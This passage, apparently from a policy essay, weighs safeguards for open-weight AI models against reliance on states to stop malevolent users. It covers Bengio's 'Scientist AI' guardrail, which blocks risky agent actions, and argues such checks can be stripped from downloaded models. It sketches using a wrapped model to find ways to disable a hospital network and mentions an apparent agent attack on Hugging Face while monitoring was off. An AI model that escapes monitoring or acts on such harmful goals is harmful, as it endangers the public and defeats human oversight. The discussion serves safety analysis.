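If the true figure were zero, safeguards would only prevent accidents. They would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk in every row of the table, whether states stopped all malevolent attempts or none. Poor tamper resistance makes safeguards less valuable, but it also means that whether safeguards can wait depends less on trust in states.

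### Building AI that does not act

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not building autonomous systems. Özkural called this the "simplest solution" in 2014. He preferred a passive machine whose only goal is to answer questions correctly, such as one that tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. He also saw no need for robots with wills of their own, since people want a machine that does its job without having to be persuaded.

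Özkural mainly objects to machines that act like independent persons. That leaves a gap, because a machine that follows orders can still be autonomous, as ChaosGPT was, and an obedient machine would be enough for a terrorist.

Bengio and others made a more detailed proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that forms theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would include uncertainty estimates in their output. The system would learn to estimate the probability that something is true, and would get no reward for changing the world.

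The designers worry that even a predictor might influence events. If it forecast an election, for example, voters might react to the forecast and make it come true. They suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. They also want its training objective to be independent of its dealings with the real world, so it can't learn to improve its score by manipulating people.

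Scientist AI could help researchers design experiments and act as a guardrail for autonomous agents. Before each action an agent took, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to be very low, because an agent may take thousands of actions and even small risks add up.

A guardrail like this might prevent many escapes if it worked, but it is still a research plan. Companies would have to accept delays while it checked their agents' actions. They would also have to keep it on during tests, unlike OpenAI, which had not switched on its monitoring software before the attack on Hugging Face.

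None of this constrains a malevolent creator, who can build or download an agent. The proposal itself acknowledges that some people may deliberately deploy dangerous systems, for profit or to do harm. If the guardrail comes with an open-weight model, anyone running the model on their own machines can remove it. Tse and colleagues say external checks on a model's inputs and outputs are trivially easy to remove, though they think such checks still prevent accidents and deter unskilled users.

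A malevolent creator might even turn a passive system into an agent by wrapping it in a program like Auto-GPT. Someone with a copy of Scientist AI could ask it which action was most likely to disable a hospital's network, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The precautions against hidden goals would not help much, because the user would supply the goal openly.

Özkural ridiculed a similar story, in which a politician asks a machine how to win an election and gets advice that would end humanity. It is far-fetched that a question-answering machine would give an innocent user such an answer. It is much easier to imagine a user who asks how to cause harm and gets a correct answer.

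Non-autonomous AI would help protect against malevolent creators only if it replaced autonomous AI. If nobody published capable agents, a small group would have to write the program that turns a model into an agent and make it work reliably. But companies are building agents because customers want them, and many agents are already available to download.

### Whether the work can wait

The record suggests that engineers could not produce safeguards quickly once the danger was plain, which is a reason not to wait. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering over several years, yet Maiwald and colleagues still described protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem in October 2026. Filtering training data, the most durable method so far, has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers the need for it afterwards must train the model again.

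Suppose it takes three more years to develop a good safeguard and another year to train and test a model that contains it. Developers then have a year to spare if the first open-weight model able to cause a catastrophe is five years away, but they are already two years late if it is two years away. These periods are guesses, but open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so developers may not get much warning. Nobody can recall published weights, so a late safeguard would protect only the models released with it.

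The blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), written when OpenAI was founded with a promise to share its work. He imagined a careful Dr. Good, who tests her AI for years, and a careless Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests. If Dr. Good publishes her unfinished work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing, so the most careless developer anywhere sets the pace for everyone.

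Alexander was thinking about accidents. He wrote that he would be delighted to learn that a "Dr. Evil" was using a superintelligence, because it would mean somebody could control one. He also assumed that AI might go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond a human's within weeks. He accepted that openness makes more sense if progress is slow. Since he wrote, AI has improved over years rather than weeks, giving researchers time to test safeguards. But his point about publication applies just as well to a malevolent stranger, who can also take a system before its developer has finished making it safe.

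Dr. Good's problem is also an argument against some safeguards, because if testing them slows careful developers down, careless ones may publish first. A safeguard that adds less than 1% to the cost of training a model is unlikely to change who publishes first, but a guardrail that delays every action an agent takes might.

A stronger reason to wait is that money and skilled people are limited. They might do more good in policing, guarding the weights of dangerous models, or protecting hospitals and power grids than in developing safeguards. In the invented example, suppose the same effort could either provide the safeguards or halve the number of malevolent attempts that get past states.

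- If states already stop 90% of attempts, better policing raises this to 95% and removes 0.25 percentage points of risk. Safeguards remove 0.6.
- If states stop only 50%, better policing raises this to 75% and removes 1.25 points. Safeguards remove 1.0.

Safeguards and improvements in states' prevention are equally valuable when states stop two-thirds of attempts. Above that level, safeguards are the better use of effort, because states have fewer attempts left to stop while the risk of accidents stays the same. Below it, improving prevention may be the better use. Trust in states is therefore a reason to prioritize safeguards, contrary to the reassuring argument.

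This assumes that both cost the same, and nobody knows whether they do. The choice is also less stark in practice, because a specialist in training AI models would not necessarily make a good detective, and AI companies can pay for filtering while governments pay for police. The two compete more for computer security experts, since the same people might guard a laboratory's model weights, test its agents or repair a hospital's network.

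Safeguards could also do harm by making developers overconfident. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can lead reviewers to think a safeguard is more durable than it is. A company might then publish a model it would otherwise have withheld. If safeguards cut the success rate of malevolent attempts by a fifth but the extra publication increases the number of attempts by more than a quarter, the overall risk from such attempts rises. This danger seems serious because most defences have done badly when outsiders attacked them.

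The remedy is to delay publishing a model until its safeguards are ready. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then gave more people access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Researchers, small companies and people defending their own networks all benefit from open models, so they lose out during such a delay. But a developer that finds a fault in that time can still withdraw the model.
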